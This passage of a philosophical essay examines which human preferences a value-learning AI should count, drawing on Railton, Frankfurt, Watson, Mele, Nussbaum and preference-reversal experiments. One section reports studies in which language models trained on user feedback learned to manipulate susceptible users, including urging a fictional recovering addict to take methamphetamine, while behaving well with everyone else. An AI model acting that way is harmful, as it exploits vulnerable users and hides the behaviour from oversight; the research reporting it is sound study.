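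The parliament's answer depends on who its delegates are. If most of the lives someone could lead would drive them insane, randomly chosen delegates might produce what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". Sufficiently detailed simulations might also be people, in which case the machine's makers would have obligations to them. A vote among different people doesn't settle how to compare their well-being, and it isn't obvious why a vote among one person's selves would. Muehlhauser and Williamson want the vote only as evidence of a person's values. They say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew the result, which seems right.

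Sobel's next objections depend on the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias. Sobel's later article uses the example of a first kiss. Someone who has kissed many people can no longer find out what it would have been like to kiss a different person first. To compare all possible lives fairly, then, the informed self would have to live one, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel argues that these memories would be a poor guide, because suddenly remembering a life from a changed outlook may be very unlike living it. The process might also drive the informed self mad. We could stipulate that the informed self stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the actual person to speak for them would go mad.

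The parliament doesn't require amnesia, because each delegate lives only one life. But this also means that no delegate can compare that life with all the others from experience, and some may misjudge how good their own is. Yudkowsky's machine would survey abstract models of the lives instead of living them, and it would forget nothing. This assumes that one can judge an experience from an accurate model without having it, which is sometimes true. People who have lost their religious faith can often describe what it was like without believing again. But they might have described it differently as believers, and Sobel could fairly ask which description the machine should use.

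The order in which a person learns things is also a problem for Railton. He hopes to extrapolate from A to A+ by correcting A's beliefs a few at a time, since we often know how a small correction would change someone's desires. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. This method leads to a single A+ only if the corrections give the same result in any order, which Railton admits is a big assumption.

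Sobel also has a more general worry, quoted in Murphy (1999), that the limitations idealisation removes help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. Someone who knows how every detective story ends has lost a reason to read one. Railton's adviser could still recommend a good one to A. But an adviser who has outgrown everything A enjoys may think poorly of A's life, and Sobel fears that the adviser might even think A better off dead.

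Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, grants that information often improves desires. For example, he would stop wanting to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused. But he largely agrees with Sobel's criticism of the theories built on such cases. Learning enough to compare all one's possible lives would take lifetimes. Requiring only what science has discovered so far would be less demanding, but then a person's good would depend on when they lived. In 1750, for example, a feverish patient's desire to be bled might have passed the test.

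One reply to Loeb is that we can imagine an informed self who learns far more than any human could. Loeb answers that the laws of human psychology do not allow for such a person. Physics may still allow for one, but then the self whose advice we seek might be very unlike us.

### Advice from a stranger

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices that would make us different people, such as the choice between a religious life and a secular one. She argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and that an informed self may care about other things. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) describes someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The informed self has to feel empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes the friends. If the actual person feels none, the informed self's wishes may not move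 them, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary self craves it. Murphy compares the objection to a familiar criticism of the philosopher John Rawls, that the decisions of imaginary people in an imaginary contract do not bind real ones.

Rosati also doubts that any single adviser could appreciate every life. She argues that an adviser who fully understood both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness would need to have no personality of its own, so it could not prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible.

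Norlin suggests an adviser who knows everything the person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. This adviser would remain recognisably the same person, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the proposal. It would leave some errors that the person couldn't understand well enough to correct, though a doctor can usually tell a patient what a drug will do without teaching them pharmacology.

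Beaulieu (1997) replies instead that people's ideals about what sort of person to be are among their motives. If the tactless friend would like to be kinder, an empathetic adviser appeals to something he cares about. Beaulieu's reply gives him no reason to listen to the adviser if he has no such ideal.

Shemmer imagines an informed self who converts to a religion, a step the evidence permits but does not require, and who wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person would be unreasonable to do so, even after learning of this wish. Shemmer therefore proposes that advice should count only if someone whom the actual person reasonably trusts could, at least in principle, see the justification for it. The advice that Lonnie drink clear liquids passes this test because a doctor could explain it, but the advice to convert does not. Shemmer thinks this restriction makes the theory coherent,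 but that the theory then defines something that falls short of our ordinary idea of well-being.

Carlsmith suggests that a version of himself with anything like full information might need a brain the size of a galaxy, and he calls this version "galaxy Joe". Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which intricate patterns of light ricochet off tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has become alien to him.

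If an informed self's wishes define a person's values, Carlsmith would be wrong to choose the puppies, even if he didn't understand why. But few people deciding whether to euthanise a dog would defer to a galaxy-sized mind that had once been that dog. Shemmer's restriction might not exclude galaxy Joe's advice, because a series of gradually cleverer Joes could each vouch for the next.

### Why idealise at all

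Enoch's watch argument is part of a dilemma for anyone who thinks that desires make things good for people. The natural choice is to count the desires people actually have, but then poison is good for anyone who wants to drink it because they mistake it for water. Idealised desires give more plausible results. But Enoch thinks that plausible results are not enough, since many different theories could be made to give them, and that choosing idealised desires for this reason alone is ad hoc.

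Sobel's main answer is that an uninformed desire is in a sense not for its object as it really is, which gives an independent reason to idealise. He also doubts that anyone chose full information to secure particular results. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, which would make these theories a poor way to secure such results.

Enoch thinks that actual desires have an initial advantage over hypothetical ones, because a good that satisfies only hypothetical desires would be alien to the actual person. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because any desire formed after hearing the answer would be alien. This seems right about restaurants, where the visitor already wants a good dinner, but it doesn't show that galaxy Joe's desires belong to Carlsmith.

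Enoch makes an exception for theories that openly revise our ordinary ideas about value, and Sobel notes that many prominent defenders of idealisation offered their theories as such revisions. The designer of a machine can likewise propose informed desires as a good aim for the machine without claiming that they are what people already mean by "good".

### What information can correct

The philosopher Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, keeps a person's actual terminal values and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. The criterion is most reliable when used this way. Lonnie wants to feel better and Ana presumably wants to stay healthy, so correcting their beliefs about milk or cigarettes can serve something they already want.

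Mistakes about what a thing is are nearly as easy to correct. Carlsmith imagines Alfred, who wants his puppy Doggo to be happy and doesn't know that Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way, just as Loeb would stop wanting to see the man hanged.

Even in these cases, the machine has to know which aim the preference serves. Lonnie is homesick as well as thirsty, and craves milk partly because it is familiar. A glass of water would relieve his dehydration but might not satisfy everything he wanted.

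Information settles much less about terminal values. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, though only boring news is on. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Telling him would help if he loves music, but suppose we don't know whether he does. If we go by his present tastes, we may fail someone who has never listened to music and would love it. But going by the tastes he would acquire with full information may mean sending a man who feels nothing for music to a festival he won't enjoy. Zhuang argues that if we cannot tell what the informed David would want, the theory risks circularity, because it rests on a personal desire that it does not explain. Railton could reply that there may be a fact about David that nobody else knows.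 That would save the definition, but a machine that cannot discover the fact will have to guess what the informed David would want.

Information also doesn't remove a desire whose owner already has the facts right, as Harriet does and the Fred who hates Steve may. Railton accepts that some people may be made so that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing. He would rather call a cruel desire immoral than deny that satisfying it could be part of someone's good. Full information might not undo the effect of Arbital's pill, since someone who has swallowed it could learn exactly how it changed their brain and still think the murders are right.

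## Whether the person endorses the preference, and how they came to have it

Harriet wants her co-worker to fail, even though she knows exactly what failure would do to them, and more facts will not change that. But she wishes she didn't have this desire, which counts against including it in her extrapolated values. A person endorses a desire if, on reflection, they approve of having it and acting on it. If endorsement is the criterion, a person's extrapolated values leave out any desire they disown.

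### Wanting to want

The best-known account of endorsement is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have some other desire. Some second-order desires come only from curiosity. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, while being sure that he never wants to take the drug. Frankfurt doesn't count this as a "second-order volition", which is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act.

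Frankfurt imagines two addicts who always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. Frankfurt thinks this addict can therefore say truthfully that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same two desires and may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on.

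The two men behave alike toward the drug, but by this criterion the unwilling addict's craving is a spurious preference. The criterion doesn't classify the wanton's craving either way, because he has neither endorsed nor disowned it. It leaves many other preferences unclassified for the same reason, since most people have never asked themselves whether they approve of most of what they want.

Frankfurt also allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. This is a drawback if a machine is going to discard people's desires because of those volitions, though it doesn't undermine Frankfurt's own project of explaining what makes someone a person with free will.

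### Valuing instead of wanting

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that a second-order volition is only one more desire. If someone has two conflicting first-order desires, a desire about them adds another competing desire without showing which one is truly the person's own. The person might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and the same could happen at every higher level.

Frankfurt anticipated this regress and replied that a person can stop it by identifying decisively with a desire. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has decided that there are no further questions to ask about that wish. Watson finds this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider any higher-order desires. And if commitment is what matters, a person can commit himself directly to a course of action, which makes the orders of desire unnecessary.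 People deliberating usually ask what is worth doing and seldom ask which of their desires they would like to be moved by.

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life.

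On Watson's view, appetite can be part of why we value something. We value dinner partly because we get hungry, and most of us would feel the loss if tasteless capsules kept us nourished and ended hunger. A machine that followed Watson would therefore have no grounds for discarding a preference just because it is an appetite.

The account also stops the regress in a better place, because a person can reject some of their values only by relying on others, and so can't step back from all of them at once. But this doesn't settle which values should prevail when a person has two sets. Watson accepts that some conflicts have no resolution. He also warns that a desire can colour someone's judgement for as long as it lasts. Ana might say at a party that a cigarette is one of life's pleasures, and deny it both the day before and the day after. Watson's remedy is to trust what the person thinks in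 a cool moment. This seems right for Ana, but less so for a man who can admit only after a few drinks that he hates his profession.

Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, distinguishes concerns that are central to a person's identity from those that are peripheral. He reaches this distinction by asking which character traits an ideal version of a person would have. If Noggle became more spiritual, a life of meditation might appeal to him, and if he became more worldly, he might leave philosophy for a business degree. Calling either set of traits ideal presupposes a view of what makes a life good. CEV tries to avoid this by using the traits that people themselves wish for, though a monk and a banker will wish for different ones. Noggle's distinction helps with Harriet if her spite is temporary and her kindness is lifelong, but it helps less with a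 man who has organised his life around a feud.

### Fred's case, step by step

Fred, who wants to kill Steve, is a harder case than Harriet because he doesn't disown his wish. Yudkowsky first mentions an easier version, in which Fred's desire to murder Steve is deeply repressed and he consciously believes that murder is wrong. Fred doesn't endorse that desire, which settles the case. In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and believes he is protecting people.

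The first step in Yudkowsky's procedure is to trace the decision to Fred's hatred. The next is to look for something in Fred that condemns this motive, in this case his wish to be free of hatred. The third is to check that this wish doesn't depend on a false belief, since it should persist even if Fred stops believing in celestial beings. The hatred is reduced in the model of Fred only after these steps, to see whether he would still make the same decision.

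That last operation is not enough by itself to establish the conclusion. If we reduced a father's love for his daughter, he might well regret having given her a kidney, but nobody would conclude that he had never really wanted to. Unlike the father, Fred wants to be rid of the feeling, in his case hatred, and we use that aspiration to choose which feeling to reduce. Without a guide like this, the method could discredit any preference that rests on a feeling. It also follows that if Fred were proud of his hatred, murdering Steve would remain among his extrapolated values. Yudkowsky would still not kill Steve for him, because Yudkowsky's own ethics forbid it.

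Yudkowsky calls the result a medium-distance extrapolation because Fred would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious to him in retrospect. People readily agree with a short-distance extrapolation once someone explains it, but find a long-distance one incomprehensible. Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely edit their own feelings, we would treat Fred's later horror much as we treat his regret at choosing the wrong box.

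CEV turns endorsement into a general rule by first asking whether the person would want a given desire to count. But it is hard to decide which version of the person should answer. Fred as he is now believes his own story and will say that his wish to stop Steve should count. His answer is useful only once he has learned what his motive is, so some extrapolation must come before the question that is meant to govern it. Yudkowsky proposes starting with a tolerable procedure and letting it revise itself. He admits that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards.

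### Disowning a harmless desire

Watson describes a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and a sign of his corrupt nature. This man sees no loss in giving up sex, unlike a celibate who sees some value in it but gives it up for something better.

Frankfurt's criterion excludes the man's desire because he does not want it to move him. Watson's excludes it because he assigns it no value, and the CEV rule excludes it because he would not want it counted. The case is very similar in structure to Fred's, including the religious picture and the hope of becoming purer. Yet most readers of Watson's article will presumably think that the desire to murder should be excluded and the sexual desire should be kept.

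One way to separate the cases is to correct the man's beliefs. Fred's aspiration outlives his belief in celestial beings. If the man stopped believing in the devil and his shame then faded, disowning the desire was a mistake that information corrected. His shame might also outlive the belief, but Watson can answer that, because he thinks upbringing can leave attitudes that no longer reflect a person's judgement. Someone taught that divorce is always wicked may still shrink from it after they stop seeing any justification for their marriage. Such an aversion may sound like a value, but the person no longer endorses it.

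But suppose the man no longer believes in the devil and, when calm, still sincerely judges that sexual desire is degrading and that he would live better without it. He has no false belief to correct, and his attitude is more than a leftover reflex. By the test of endorsement, his judgement then counts and the desire does not. Anyone who still wants to count the desire must either find something wrong with how he came to that judgement or say that the desire is harmless and part of a decent life. That second claim may well be true, but it comes from the observer's values, not the man's.

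### What observers take for the true self

Experiments suggest that observers routinely bring in their own values in this way. Psychologists use "true self" for what people mean when they talk about who someone really is, deep down. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe in which participants read about a man whose feelings conflicted with his beliefs. In one version, he felt a strong distaste for people who engaged in homosexual behaviour but concluded on reflection that such behaviour was acceptable. In the other, he had a strong desire to sleep with men but concluded on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. The researchers asked participants whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

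People who identify the true self with reflection should say that the man's belief belongs to his true self in both versions, and people who identify it with raw feeling should say that it doesn't in either. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to his true self and the condemning belief did not, while conservatives tended to say the opposite.

In another study from the same project, participants judged people who had changed for the better or for the worse, and thought the good changes reflected the true self more than the bad ones did. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this with 803 Americans recruited online and found the same tendency. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, gives the effect size (partial eta squared) for the forced-choice question as 0.39 in the original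 and 0.20 in the repeat. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the variation in answers goes with the kind of change. On a rating scale, according to the replication team's reply to reviewers, good changes averaged 68.4 and bad ones 54.9, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The tendency looks real but weaker than the original study suggested, and many participants must have rated some bad changes as high as or higher than others rated good ones.

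Newman, De Freitas and Knobe asked whether the same tendency affects judgements about what a person values. They used two stories from Knobe and Roedder about a man called Jim. In the first, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. In the second, he believes he ought to favour his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on that. In both, he wishes the pull would go away. Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts both imply that Jim doesn't value what he is pulled towards in either story. People in Knobe and Roedder's study tended to agree about the first story, but they said that Jim did value racial equality in the second.

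Newman and colleagues ran five experiments on this pattern and three similar ones, which concern whether a person is happy, shows weakness of will, or deserves praise or blame. In four of the experiments, they repeated an earlier study with its original stories, added a question about the true self, and tested whether the answers statistically accounted for the pattern. Using existing materials and the same method of analysis throughout left them little room to pick favourable results. They conclude that beliefs about a good true self lie behind all four patterns. However, a statistical link doesn't show which judgment came first, since participants might decide that Jim values equality and then assign that value to his true self. In the fifth experiment, the researchers manipulated beliefs about the true self directly, so it is the more important evidence that the beliefs come first.

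Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that philosophers have misread their favourite example, in which Sandra craves heroin but wishes she didn't. Most people think the craving is not part of her true self. But if Sandra instead feels a visceral aversion to heroin, and wishes she could lose it because her friends all use the drug, people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self, although she rejects it just as firmly. In a neutral case, a student is drawn to one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another. Knobe says most people see the unreflective pull as part of her true self, though he gives no figures. He suspects that endorsement only seems to matter because the desires people disown are usually bad.

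These findings about observers show that our reactions to examples are poor evidence for either Frankfurt's or Watson's theory of what a person values, though they don't show that either theory is wrong. Fred's case is easy to accept partly because murder is wrong. The second Jim is loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, who helps a runaway slave out of affection while believing that he is doing wrong. Suppose Huck also hopes to become a boy who obeys the rules. If we reduced his affection in the model, he would be horrified at what he had done, and Yudkowsky's steps would leave the rescue out of his volition. Yudkowsky could reply that Huck would give up his moral beliefs if he knew more and heard more arguments. That may be true, but most readers approve of the rescue without relying on that prediction.

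An observer's confidence that someone "doesn't really want that" is weak evidence about the person's values, because the observer would probably feel just as sure about any desire they disapproved of. Agreement among observers adds little if they share a morality. One check is to put the same case to people with opposing views, as in the study of liberals and conservatives. If their verdicts divide along political lines, the verdicts reflect the observers' own values. A machine trained on one side's verdicts would attribute that side's values to everyone.

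### Endorsements that somebody else installed

Even an honest and accurate report of endorsement can mislead, because someone may have implanted the endorsement. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has thought about her life and decided that philosophy matters most. Beth has wider interests and works less. Their dean wants Beth to work more, so he hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, reflects on the change and approves of it wholeheartedly. She now has the same values as Ann, holds them as strongly and endorses them as fully. If we still think that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not, the difference must be in how they acquired it.

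Under Mele's condition, a value is compelled if it arrived by bypassing the person's capacity to control their own mental life, and the person did not arrange the bypassing, is practically unable to shed the value, and had no earlier values of their own that would have supported it. The exception for bypassing that people arrange themselves is sensible. If Ana pays a hypnotist to remove her craving for cigarettes, her resulting preference not to smoke is her own.

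In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman judges a desire by the person's own attitude to how it developed. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits reflection, and the person must be minimally rational and not deceiving themselves. The day before, Beth would presumably have objected to the dean's plan, so her new devotion is not autonomous by this test.

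Frankfurt rejected conditions of this kind. He held that if a person fully identifies with what moves them, it does not matter how they came to do so. Beth's case gives his view some support, since she may spend the next thirty years doing philosophy that she loves, and at some point restoring her old values would itself look like brainwashing.

A preference's history helps most when the person had earlier values we can consult, as in the cases of Arbital's murder pill and Beth. The man who hates his sexual desires may have had none, because his family taught him about the devil before he had values with which to resist. Everyone acquires their first values this way, including the good ones, and evolution also shaped people's desires without any input from their judgement. A condition strict enough to exclude everything people acquired unexamined would leave nobody with any values. Christman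 can say that the man's upbringing inhibited reflection while a kinder one would have encouraged it, which is a real difference but one of degree.

### Wanting less because less is on offer

In the fable, a fox cannot reach the grapes and decides, without anyone implanting the idea, that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this adaptive preference formation, in which a person adjusts their wants to a restricted set of options. In Elster's account, the adjustment eases frustration and happens without the person's awareness. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended. Two people may therefore be equally content with a limited life, and we can tell which of them chose to be content only by looking at how their preferences formed.

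Martha Nussbaum takes up the social version in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of the women she describes, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, earned less than the men, had no prospect of promotion, and seemed to accept this as how things were. If we ask only what Jayamma wants, we find little wrong with her situation. Nussbaum concludes that satisfied preferences are a poor guide to justice, and proposes a list of capabilities that every person should have, such as bodily health and control over their surroundings. This standard doesn't depend on what people have learned to expect.

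Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), worries that outsiders can easily misuse the idea of adaptive preferences. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and that we have reason to think the person would change after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. The preference of a woman who eats last and least in a poor household may meet all three conditions. But she may be eating less deliberately, to keep the goodwill of relatives on whom she depends. In that case she has no distorted value to correct, because she wants more food but judges that asking for it would put too much of that goodwill at risk.

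Critics object that discounting such preferences is paternalistic, because it treats poor or oppressed people as less able than others to say what they want and gives outsiders a reason to stop listening to them. Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that people who dismiss a disabled person's satisfaction with their life as adaptation have already assumed that disability is bad. Everyone adapts to limits, and few people suspect a contented man of deceiving himself because he has stopped wishing he could fly. The true-self experiments show a similar pattern, in which an observer decides what is good and then explains away the preferences of anyone who disagrees.

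Khader accepts much of this. She does not treat adaptive preferences as a failure of autonomy, and she wants outsiders to work out with the people concerned what should change. Her test has the advantage of making a prediction, which could be checked by offering Jayamma equal pay, giving her time to get used to it, and seeing whether she prefers it. If the diagnosis is wrong, offering her the option also does far less damage than overruling her. But predicting what she would want in better conditions still requires someone to say which conditions are better, and Khader has to rely on her notion of flourishing for that.

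### Persuasion that would work whatever it said

Most changes of mind fall somewhere between brainwashing and slow adaptation. To sort them, Carlsmith distrusts any influence that would have changed the person's mind whatever its content. The usual reason for this rule is that a method that can produce any belief does not track the truth. Carlsmith points out that this reason does not apply if a person's values are whatever the right idealisation produces, because there is then no independent truth to track.

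The rule is also too broad, because it covers things like love of one's home town. Most people already know that they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and it doesn't trouble them. But someone who learned that they wanted a watch only because an advertiser had shown it beside attractive people might want it less. These cases suggest asking whether the person would keep the preference after learning how they acquired it.

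That question doesn't help with the novel that turns altruists into egoists, because the converts already know that the novel changed them. Carlsmith's bliss machine raises the same difficulty. It changes its users through strong reward signals, which he supposes are the same in kind as those from travel or romantic love. Users might fully understand this and still keep their new priorities.

An altruist who knew beforehand that the novel would make her an egoist would resist reading it, so her later egoism fails Christman's condition. But a committed racist would resist just as firmly a book that would make him care about people of other races. If his resistance counts as hers does, his later concern for them is spurious too. We could argue that it isn't spurious because the book corrected his false beliefs about other people, which is often how such conversions work. If the book corrected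 none, as when the change comes from sympathy alone, the condition favors whatever the person happened to value first.

Mele's question about bypassing is harder to apply to books than to brainwashers. A novel works through understanding and imagination, capacities people use to control their values. It can still be manipulative if its author chose each scene for its effect and hid what would have weakened that effect. Manipulation in this sense depends on how the influence relates to the person's judgement, which readers can't always detect for themselves.

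### Machines that change the preferences they learn from

Training on human approval raises Beth's problem on a larger scale, because one way to earn approval is to change people until they approve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a machine's goal when its actions can change what people want. Each either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

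Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users who rewarded it. Even when only about 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a check on average behaviour could easily have missed the problem. In one exchange, a model urged a fictional recovering addict called Pedro to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. Pedro is an example of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the feedback used for training came from the craving he was trying to resist. Adding safety training or filtering out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training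 can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often real people would give in to it.

Evidence from real use is less dramatic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for signs that it might be distorting people's beliefs, making their value judgements for them, or leading them to act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users let Claude make moral judgements about people they knew, or appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. The study measured the potential for harm in the text of the conversations, and could not establish whether anyone's values had changed. Users approved more of conversations with greater potential for harm, which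 is a reason to doubt any method that treats approval as evidence of what people value.

A developer could respond by scoring a system against the wishes users had before the conversation. That would remove the reward for talking Pedro into taking the drug. It would also give the system no credit for helping someone overcome a prejudice they had wanted to keep.

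## Whether a preference is stable across circumstances

Scoring a system against the wishes people had before a conversation assumes that those wishes were settled, and they may not have been. Pedro might want to stay off methamphetamine when a counsellor asks him on Monday but want to take it when a dealer asks him on Friday. A preference is stable if it persists when circumstances that should not matter to it change. Whether an unstable preference should be treated as spurious depends on which circumstances changed.

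### Four things to vary

The case for requiring stability is strongest when only the wording of a choice changes. A surgeon can tell a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation, or that one in ten dies. If the patient would agree after the first description but refuse after the second, at least one of those answers depends on something other than the operation itself.

Moods and bodily states can change what an option is worth. Soup is better on a cold day, so a preference for it can be genuine even if it disappears in a heatwave. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. They treat a person as choosing a plan for what to eat if hungry and what to eat if not, and only the plan needs to stay the same. Someone who shops while hungry and buys too much for next week has let today's hunger affect a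 decision about other days. But a mood can also help people understand what is at stake. A lonely man may understand the value of friendship better than he does in company, so his calmer judgement isn't always the better one.

The order in which people encounter facts and arguments affects them, even when they are experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers' verdicts and their later support for a general principle about when such sacrifices are permissible. If full information is what makes a preference genuine, order shouldn't matter, since two people who learn the same things in different orders end up equally well informed.

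A preference that would persist across upbringings and cultures doesn't depend on where a person happened to be born. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen worried that one of his own beliefs did depend on his background. As a student at Oxford he had come to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that most of his contemporaries at Harvard rejected. Both groups had presumably heard much the same arguments, so he suspected that he held his view because he had gone to Oxford. People also ask whether adaptive preferences, such as Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, depend on upbringing. Stability across upbringings is the hardest of the four kinds to test, because we can't raise the same person again in a different culture.

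### Asking for a choice and asking for a price

The best-known evidence of instability comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered students pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value (the average result over many plays). In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95). The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94).

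In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each of twelve pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If their preferences were the same in both tasks, they would ask more for the bet they had chosen. Lichtenstein and Slovic report results for six pairs with no bets in common, and say the other six gave virtually identical results. In the six reported pairs, 127 of the students (73 per cent) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 per cent of the students never made it. The students were not indifferent when they chose, since their preference for the safe bet averaged 3.10 on a four-point scale of strength when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

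Lichtenstein and Slovic think the pattern arises because people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win, then adjusting it down too little for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Reversals were less common in a second experiment, in which people gave buying prices. Differences in the amount to win affected only prices, and differences in the amount to lose affected only choices.

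Carelessness seems unlikely to explain the result. In a third experiment, fourteen students played for real money and answered each question three times. Before the final answer, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still priced the long shot higher in about 56 per cent of the cases where they had finally chosen the safe bet. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a repeat of the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with 44 players, seven of whom worked as dealers. The players priced the long shot higher in 185 of the 229 cases where they chose the safe bet, or 81 per cent.

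The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which players could pay to avoid. In 85 of the 112 cases where players chose the bet with the larger possible loss, they later valued it lower than the other bet. This makes it unlikely that people overprice long shots only because they enjoy playing them.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method, but that Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets being played before they decided, which made the standard reversal less common but still more common than its opposite. López-Pérez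 and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, found that the rate didn't fall as predicted when people could more easily recall one bet while pricing the other.

The problem extends beyond these pairs of bets. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers and found that the estimates varied systematically with how people were asked. A value learner could therefore reach different conclusions about someone's preferences depending on whether it collects their choices or the prices they give.

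Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that the strain of combining a bet's odds with the amounts at stake leads people to use shortcuts that misrepresent their underlying values. But their results are equally consistent with people having no underlying ranking of these bets. The bets in each pair are also nearly equal in expected value, so the experiments don't show that preferences are unstable when one option is much better than the other.

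### Defending an opinion one did not give

Moral opinions might seem more firmly held than preferences about bets. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a conjuring trick to test how firmly people hold them. The experimenters asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others current controversies in Sweden, such as whether the government should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. The experimenters then asked them to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. By then, a slip of paper had come away from the page, exposing reversed versions of two of the statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should.

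Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters read transcripts with all mention of the ratings removed, and agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of reversals of the most extreme ratings.

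Hall and colleagues consider using this choice blindness as an "acid test", so that an opinion would count as a real attitude only if the person holding it noticed when it was reversed. They are reluctant to adopt this test because it would imply that about half of Swedes have no articulated attitude on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also suggest that accepting a reversal may show a useful openness on complicated questions.

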